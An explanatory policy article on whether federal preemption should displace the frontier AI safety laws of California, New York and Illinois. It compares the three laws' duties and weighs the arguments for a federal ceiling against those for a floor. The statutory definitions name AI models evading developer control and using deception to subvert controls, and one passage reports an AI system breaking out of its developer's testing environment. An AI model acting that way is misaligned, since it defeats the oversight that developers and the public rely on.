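# Federal Preemption and State Frontier AI Safety Laws

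## What the state laws require and how federal law can displace them

Three American states regulate the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December, and Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. These state frontier laws concern catastrophes in which a model helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a large cyberattack unsupervised or escapes its maker's control. Congress has passed no comparable statute. Since 2025, the White House, parts of the technology industry and some members of Congress have tried to remove state AI rules. Their main legal tool is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

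### Who the laws cover

The three statutes share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the final version of the RAISE Act) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all apply to frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

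A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but they do not have to write a safety plan.

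New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities. California's SB 53 has neither limit. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 may therefore reach conduct outside California, which matters for challenges under the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that limits state burdens on interstate trade.

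All three laws turn on the same definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
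- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere.

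### What developers must do

The central duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statutes require the framework to cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer would treat a model as dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model internally before release. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must then comply with what it has published. The state can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The developer must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

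Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving the release date, intended uses, any general restrictions on use and similar details. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

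Developers must also report critical safety incidents. These are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), loss of control of a model, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. Theft and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights but nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to report the theft. Deception counts without any injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

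SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois give 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, all three laws require a report to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A company that offers one model nationwide will probably follow the 72-hour deadline everywhere. The reports are exempt from open-records laws, but state agencies must publish anonymized summaries each year, beginning in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

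Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with the framework and disclosure duties. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes any material deviation from the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) calls these provisions well designed but doubts that they will work on their own. The developer selects and pays its auditor, and the act gives no agency express power to write detailed audit standards, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. That prediction is untested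 because no audit has taken place yet.

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. California's SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but need not show that the company broke any law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

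New York and Illinois, unlike California, bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current ownership disclosure statement. The statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of a privately held company, but only holders of 50 percent or more of a publicly traded one. Developers also share the cost of running each state's program, and New York charges a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected filing.

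| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
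| Ownership filing | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

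In each state, the attorney general brings the penalty cases, and private citizens cannot sue for these penalties. The Illinois bill, as engrossed before final passage, makes the attorney general's power exclusive.

### Where each law stands

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) and leaves California's other laws in force. In late September, the California Attorney General's Office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as part of an ongoing investigation into incidents involving the company's models. The office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without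 adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

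Most provisions of Illinois's law take effect at the start of 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but the act delays the framework and audit duties until 2028.

### How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

The legislature first passed a much stronger bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate it. The bill also required "appropriate safeguards" against that risk and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could seek an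 injunction.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. The amendments of 27 March 2026 replaced the original article with one modeled on SB 53, nine months before any of it was due to apply. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and the general duty to put safeguards in place, and they cut penalties by 90%.

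The definition of a large developer also changed. The original bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The final law uses SB 53's revenue test, so a heavily funded laboratory with few sales could have been covered by the original bill but now escapes most of the duties. The final law also narrowed incident reporting. The original bill required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights, and critical failures of technical controls, when these gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, even if no injury had occurred.

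New York's final act created the oversight office, gave it power to write regulations and to consider further reporting requirements, and added the ownership filings. It also lowered the casualty figure from 100 people to just over 50. In exchange, the state gave up its power to forbid a release on grounds of danger, which neither California nor Illinois has in its frontier law. All three states are left with a disclosure system in which the developer sets the safety standard and the state can punish departures from it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common regulatory template across the three states.

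### How preemption works

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes valid federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Courts therefore must not enforce a state law that federal law displaces. The displacing law is usually a federal statute or a regulation that Congress authorized an agency to issue.

Express preemption occurs when a federal statute includes a clause displacing state law. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, for example, bars states from requiring a nutrition panel that differs from the federal one, so a cereal maker can print one panel for the whole country. Disputes about express preemption are mostly about wording, because a court has to decide which state laws the clause covers.

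Courts can also infer preemption when a statute doesn't mention it. Under field preemption, they conclude that Congress has reserved a whole subject, such as radiation safety at nuclear power plants, for federal regulation. A state cannot add its own radiation safety standards for a reactor, even if they are consistent with the federal ones, but the Supreme Court held in 1983 that it may refuse new plants for economic reasons.

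Conflict preemption applies where federal and state law cannot operate together. The Supreme Court gave an example in a 1963 case about avocados. If federal orders forbade the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and California excluded those with less than 8 percent, no grower could satisfy both. Judges also find a conflict where a state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve, a looser test that gives them more discretion.

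Federal and state laws can set different deadlines without making it impossible to obey both. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and said nothing about state law, a company could comply with both that rule and New York's by reporting within 72 hours. To displace New York's deadline, opponents would need an express preemption clause or would have to persuade a court that Congress meant to guarantee developers the full 15 days. This is why the fight in Congress has centered on the wording of preemption clauses.

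### Floors, ceilings and exceptions

A federal floor sets a minimum and leaves states free to require more. The federal minimum wage is a floor, for example, and many states set a higher one. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more, as federal law does for nutrition labels. The same federal standard can be either, depending on what the statute says about state law. A federal 15-day reporting deadline would leave New York's 72-hour rule in force if it were a floor and displace it if it were a ceiling.

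Congress can make exceptions to a ceiling with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive. The 1990 labeling act has one for food safety warnings, so a state may require such a warning on a package even though it cannot regulate the nutrition panel. AI bills often save "generally applicable" laws, which apply to everyone and do not single out AI. Congress can also let a state ask a federal agency for a waiver, which is permission, granted case by case, to enforce a rule that would otherwise be preempted. California's permission to set its own car-emission standards is the best-known example.

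The state frontier laws already let developers meet some state requirements by following federal rules. In California and New York, officials may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts into the designated standard satisfies the state's reporting duty by meeting it and violates state law by failing to. New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois extends this approach to its whole act, but only if the federal regime also requires equivalent independent audits. Unlike preemption, these provisions let state officials decide whether the federal rule is good enough. By its own terms, SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

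### How displacement can leave no rule at all

Preemption removes state duties without creating federal ones. Federal duties have to come from another part of the statute or from regulations that an agency writes afterward, and Congress can preempt state duties without replacing them.

Suppose Congress barred states from regulating the development of AI models and put no federal rules in their place. A developer that discovered a critical safety incident would then have no deadline for reporting it, because no federal deadline exists now. The developer could still keep a safety framework, as the leading companies did voluntarily before SB 53, but it could rewrite or abandon the framework without explaining why. General fraud or negligence law might still apply if the statute preserved it, but a lawsuit after an injury is a poor substitute for a report filed beforehand.

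In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium, a ban on state AI regulation for a set number of years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the proposal would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models and systems. Bullock says it would have replaced such laws with "essentially nothing."

A statute that imposes federal duties can still leave smaller gaps. State law may stop applying the day the federal statute is enacted, while the agency takes a year or more to write its regulations or never finishes them. The preemption clause may also cover more than the federal duties do. For instance, the 2026 House draft known as the Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on model development but contained no equivalent of the ownership filings in New York and Illinois.

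A law that preempts rules made by lower levels of government can also set its own. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Both legislatures did this in the same act that set statewide duties.

### Main federal moves, 2025 to December 2026

- 22 May 2025: The House of Representatives passes a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.
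- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws.
- June 2026: The White House issues an executive order creating a voluntary program in which developers share frontier models with the government for security testing before release.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, with federal duties for frontier developers and a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.
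- 12 June 2026: The administration uses export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model.
- July 2026: House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a narrower bill.
- November 2026: Democrats win control of both chambers of Congress, effective January 2027. A co-author of the FRONTIER Act proposes a revision.

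## The case for one national rule that displaces state law

Supporters of a federal ceiling want Congress to decide how companies may develop AI and to stop states from adding requirements. In November 2025, President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The administration published its recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026 in the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

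The White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It would bar states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening the use of AI for something that would be legal without it, or penalizing a developer because somebody else broke the law with its model. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those against fraud and those that protect children and consumers. They would also keep their zoning powers over data centers and their rules on government's own use of AI. The ban on regulating development would apply to all three state frontier laws, which govern how companies assess, secure and release their models.

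### What supporters would put in place of state rules

People who agree that a national rule should displace state law disagree about what that rule should require. The White House proposed very little on catastrophic risk. It asked Congress to make sure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, in consultation with developers. It did not recommend requiring developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents, and it opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

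Some groups wanted state law displaced even sooner. In January 2026, a coalition led by the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity urged Congress to preempt state rules temporarily while it worked on a lasting national approach (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026).

Congress can deliberately preempt state law without replacing it, and it has done so before. In the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, Congress decided that competition would serve passengers better than regulation of fares and routes. It cut the federal rules and barred states from writing their own so that they could not restore what it had just removed. Someone who thinks AI regulation does more harm than good at this stage can make the same argument. But the 2025 moratorium was far broader than the airline act, which, as LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) points out, displaced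 only state laws on rates, routes and services.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the main House bills, has long wanted preemption to come with federal duties. "We can't preempt something with nothing," he told a technology conference in February 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025). A year later he called the moratorium a "messaging amendment" that its backers had not expected to get out of committee. Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) reported that he wanted preemption and federal rules in the same statute.

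Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then proposed a single national standard that would require published risk plans, incident reports and independent audits. In their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called many of the state efforts "serious work" but objected to protections "that depend on your zip code". On this view, a federal ceiling can increase protection because it extends duties to the whole country. The gain is smaller than it sounds for frontier models, because a safety framework that a developer publishes to comply with California law is already available to everyone.

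Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has moved toward Obernolte's position. In September 2025 he offered what his committee called a "light-touch" strategy (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*) and said the moratorium was "not at all dead" (quoted in Biometric Update, *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*). A year later he was negotiating a much stricter bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court.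 The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, but a power to block releases would go beyond anything in the three state laws.

### Fifty regimes, or one large state

The most common argument for a ceiling is that complying with many state laws costs developers more than complying with one national rule. Developers offer the same product across the country, supporters say, and every state law brings its own legal review, paperwork and risk of being sued. They also expect some laws to contradict others, which would force a company to build separate versions or leave a state. They conclude that one rule is better than fifty, even if each of the fifty is reasonable on its own.

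Obernolte points to data privacy, where Congress never passed a general law and businesses now deal with statutes that differ from state to state. The argument has support in both parties. According to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads*, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including his own state's.

A second argument starts from the opposite observation, that a single state may be enough. No major developer can afford to give up California or New York, and training a separate model for one state makes no commercial sense. The strictest large state therefore sets the rule for everybody, including people who had no vote in choosing its legislature. Supporters conclude that only Congress, which answers to the whole country, should make such rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, makes this case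 in a16z's *Who Regulates AI*, naming Texas and Florida alongside California and New York as states that could govern the nation. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who describes himself as generally wary of power in Washington, supports preemption on similar grounds in Lonsdale's *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups*: the Constitution gave Congress the job of creating a national market. (Whether the Constitution already forbids such state laws is a separate matter for the courts.)

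The two arguments conflict. If developers follow the strictest state's law everywhere, they have one set of rules instead of fifty, and the remaining complaint is about who wrote it. That complaint fits the frontier laws well, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's SB 53, which in effect made it the national standard.

### National security, China and small developers

The White House also called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". The argument is that biological weapons and large cyberattacks are national threats, that the federal government is responsible for defending against them, and that states should not regulate the subject because their rules could interfere with federal strategy. The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they support federal action at least as strongly as they support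 a bar on state action. They are a reason to back Obernolte's audits or Cruz's power to block a release, but a much weaker reason to back a proposal that removes the state duties and gives developers no federal ones.

Supporters of preemption also argue that competition with China makes it urgent. In remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published as *We Must Do Both*, Cruz said that whichever nation wins the AI race will spread its values. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). This argument supports preemption only if state rules slow American developers enough to matter in the race. Because the frontier laws do not forbid any release or prescribe any safeguard, any delay would have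 to come from writing, auditing and reporting, or from a company's fear of penalties if it departs from its own plan. Houchin accepts some of that burden. When she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, she cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment as the kind of incident that companies should not keep private (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

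Finally, supporters argue that complexity favors incumbents. Obernolte said that Google has "buildings full of lawyers", while "two people in a garage" trying to start the next Google do not. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argues that a startup that must change its product for a new state law has to take engineers away from building and selling it. Large companies can absorb the same expense, so a patchwork protects them from competition. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites survey evidence that 65 percent of small businesses are concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws.

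This is a fair point about laws that cover every business using AI to screen job applicants or set prices. It barely applies to the frontier laws, because a two-person startup would fall far below the thresholds for their main duties. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors praise their bill for sparing startups in much the same way.

### The $600 billion estimate

All the economic arguments depend on how much state laws slow AI down. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

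The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper purchasing. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on consultants, accountants and other professional services over the decade. He puts the productivity gain for workers who use AI at 15 percent and supposes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent improvement, which on $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

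The other $561 billion is tax revenue. To estimate it, Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. He phases in that gain over ten years on top of the Congressional Budget Office's GDP projections, which yields about $3.2 trillion of extra output over the decade. He assumes that the Treasury collects 17.3 percent of it, the historical average.

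Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, but Wagener attributes all of it to preemption. His table labels the economy with the AI gain "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compares it with a baseline without the gain. This comparison assumes that AI would add nothing to national output by 2035 if states kept their laws. In his text, Wagener claims only that adoption would probably slow significantly and that most of the benefits would arrive after the ten-year window.

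A consistent estimate would credit preemption with only the part of the gain it causes. If uniform rules raised AI's contribution by 20 percent, the figure Wagener uses for purchasing, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion, not $561 billion. The 20 percent is itself an assumption.

Penn Wharton's own budget figure is also lower. Its researchers estimated that AI as a whole might reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, though they considered it premature to project the budget effects, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Deficits and revenue are different measures, but it is odd for removing state laws to raise more money than AI as a whole saves.

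The fixed tax share is doubtful too. Yale economists found that slow AI-driven growth would barely change federal revenue in 2030, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). In their model, rapid growth would add $216 billion that year, even as workers' share of income fell. Wagener's path adds only about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth, which looks closer to the slow case, yet he counts on $47 billion in added revenue for 2030.

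Six months earlier, his total in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) was less than half as large.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Rise in adoption credited to uniform rules | 20% | 20% |
| Purchasing savings | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
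| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The later estimate is higher even though it uses a more cautious growth forecast. In May, Wagener counted the same $120 billion of added output every year, while in November he let the gains build up from one year to the next. The November method is more sensible, but both estimates credit preemption with the full economic gain from AI.

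Neither version gives a separate figure for frontier laws. Wagener is concerned about vendors that must ship different features in different states and customers that fear lawsuits over the tools they use. The frontier laws don't require state-specific products or place any requirements on a developer's customers, so the $600 billion figure is almost no help in estimating what displacing those laws would be worth.

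### How much of a patchwork exists

Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, using National Conference of State Legislatures data updated on 10 July. By then, 131 of them, fewer than one in eight, had become law. Texas had enacted 12, and North Dakota and Utah 10 each. California had enacted three, but its governor signs many bills in the autumn.

None of the 131 was a frontier law, because California did not enact the first one until that September. Route Fifty reported at the time that the bills before state legislatures early in 2025 dealt with matters such as consumer protection, deepfakes and government use of AI. Even the White House's proposed ceiling on state law would leave some of those laws in place, so the totals overstate how many it would preempt.

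The patchwork of state laws facing frontier developers consists of three laws that largely match. A large developer can write one framework, report every incident within 72 hours and hire one auditor for Illinois. It must still deal with several state offices and with differing ownership and whistleblower rules. That is a nuisance for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, but none of these requirements forces it to build a second model or choose which state's law to obey.

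Supporters of a ceiling can reply that state laws may not stay this similar. Wagener predicts that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with some other state's. That is exaggerated for frontier laws, since the second and third states copied the first. Still, the record is only three laws passed within ten months, and Illinois's already requires an audit that the other two do not. New York's new office can also write its own regulations. And states remain willing to legislate over the industry's objections. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after CCIA had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

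The best evidence for this worry comes from New York. The original RAISE Act included a ban on unreasonably risky deployment. If the governor had accepted that version, a developer could have met every requirement in California and still been unable to deploy its model in New York. After a serious accident, another legislature might well pass the same ban, and the governor might keep it.

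## The case for letting states go further than federal law

Opponents of a federal ceiling want to leave state power alone partly because a state might one day forbid a dangerous release. Some want Congress to preempt nothing, while others want a federal floor. Both camps include Republicans, and most of the leading opponents say they would welcome national rules.

### Who opposes a ceiling

On 16 June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the three-year bar on state law in the Great American AI Act. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The signers included Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose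 own AI bill had failed earlier in the year. They argued that the bar would stop states from responding to a fast-changing technology, and they pointed to social media as a warning against letting an industry write its own rules.

The letter is better evidence of support for state power in general than for the frontier laws. Its examples are mostly chatbots that harm children, companies that take artists' work, and data centers that strain the grid. It also overstates its complaint that the draft would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. The complaint was fair for California's rule on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would have replaced part of that law with voluntary standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). But the draft contained federal duties on safety plans,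 incident reports and audits, which are the core of the three frontier laws.

Dozens of state attorneys general wrote to Congress in late 2025 to oppose a bar on state AI laws that President Trump wanted in the annual defense bill, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Attorneys general from both parties had also opposed that summer's moratorium. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested each of the administration's attempts to block state AI laws since then, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. EPIC mainly argues that only Congress can displace state law, but it also criticized the substance of the White House's March proposal as "light on protection".

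In the House, a Democratic commission on AI, co-led by Ted Lieu of California, refused to support the June draft. It said the text did not "meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Lieu promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year. When the commission was new, he told Axios that it wanted to get a national standard through Congress, and asked the White House and the industry whether they would prefer rules from 17 states. That question puts pressure on them only while states can still legislate. If Congress took away that power first, developers would have less reason to accept strong federal duties later.

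### What states have done while Congress has not

No federal law requires a frontier developer to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Later that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election concerned electricity costs, and *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described it as relatively toothless. By then, three states had enacted frontier laws.

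One risk of moving quickly is that the first legislature to act may choose a poor threshold or definition, and other states may copy the mistake. Supporters of state power reply that a bad state law is easier to correct than a bad national one, and that other states can wait to see how it works. This is the old argument that states are laboratories, and the signers of the June letter relied on it.

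The federal bills partly support the case for letting states go further. Trahan's office said the June draft would make leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers national standards. The draft used the same $500 million revenue test as the states and much the same definition of catastrophic risk. The drafters could borrow from California's law because Congress had not stopped California from writing it.

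So far, though, Congress has borrowed only wording from the state laws, none of which has yet produced a published incident summary or an audit. A three-year freeze enacted in 2026 would have ended the Illinois experiment before its first audit, due in 2028. The federal system in the draft required outside checks twice a year, so it would have produced evidence too, but only about one design, and Congress would have had nothing to compare it with.

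### A second enforcer

A law does little if the only agency that can enforce it lacks the money or the will to act. If states can also enforce it, the attorney general of California or New York can bring a case that federal regulators ignore. California's attorney general has already subpoenaed and sued OpenAI.

Trahan accepted this argument even when she supported a freeze. Under the June draft, state attorneys general could have received developers' confidential reports and enforced the federal standard, so that the federal government would not be, in her office's words, "a single point of failure". A federal ceiling can therefore allow state enforcement, but states can enforce only the federal standard. The draft let the Secretary of Commerce update key definitions, so a secretary who narrowed the definition of a safety incident would have narrowed it for every state attorney general.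 Under a federal floor, New York could keep enforcing its own definition.

Critics answer that states lack the technical staff to regulate frontier models. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, less than four months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The federal government has more expertise but not much money for it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, had an annual appropriation of $15 million when Trahan's office proposed raising it to $100 million.

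How much the shortage matters depends on what a state law requires officials to do. Present laws mostly require them to read reports and check whether a company followed its own published plan. Lawyers and investigators can do much of that, and in Illinois an outside auditor will do some of it. Some cases will still depend on technical questions, such as whether a model had crossed a danger threshold in the plan. The shortage would matter far more under a law like the original RAISE Act, where a state might have to prove that releasing a particular model was unreasonably risky. States that want to go further than disclosure will have to hire or borrow people who can make these technical judgments.

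### Today's laws as a first step

Because developers currently set their own safety standards, people who think the risks are grave see the frontier laws as a beginning. Trahan (2026) now describes them that way in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. She writes that California will soon certify independent evaluators who work with the laboratories, that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act, and that legislators in many states are asking "how far they can go, not whether to go at all".

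A ceiling would stop that process early. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the June draft would turn the current floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, told the same outlet that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". California and Illinois already protect whistleblowers, but when the narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave them no way to report violations of the new federal regime.

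States sometimes back away from strict AI rules. New York's legislature dropped its ban on unreasonably risky deployment at the governor's request. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, and EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. These retreats weaken the case for relying on states alone. They also make a federal floor more attractive than no federal law, because the national minimum would still apply if a state weakened its own rules.

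The obvious drawback of a floor is that developers would have to comply with a federal regime as well as the three existing state ones. Today a company can manage by following the strictest rule on each point, but that would stop working if states began to impose requirements that can't be ranked by strictness. For example, if five states each required an annual audit by an auditor licensed by that state, a developer might have to pay for five audits. States could avoid most of this duplication by accepting one another's audits, much as the existing laws let developers meet certain state duties through equivalent federal ones, but a floor would not require them to. Supporters of a floor have to argue that letting states respond to new dangers justifies this burden, which is probably modest for companies of this size unless many more states act.

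### Why Trahan moved from a freeze to a floor

In June, Trahan wanted a statute before the end of the year, and Republicans controlled both chambers. She told reporters there was an "urgent need" for federal rules and that she would not have started if she didn't think something had to happen in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). Her bargain with Obernolte included a temporary bar on state law, and her office defended the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to return to the subject.

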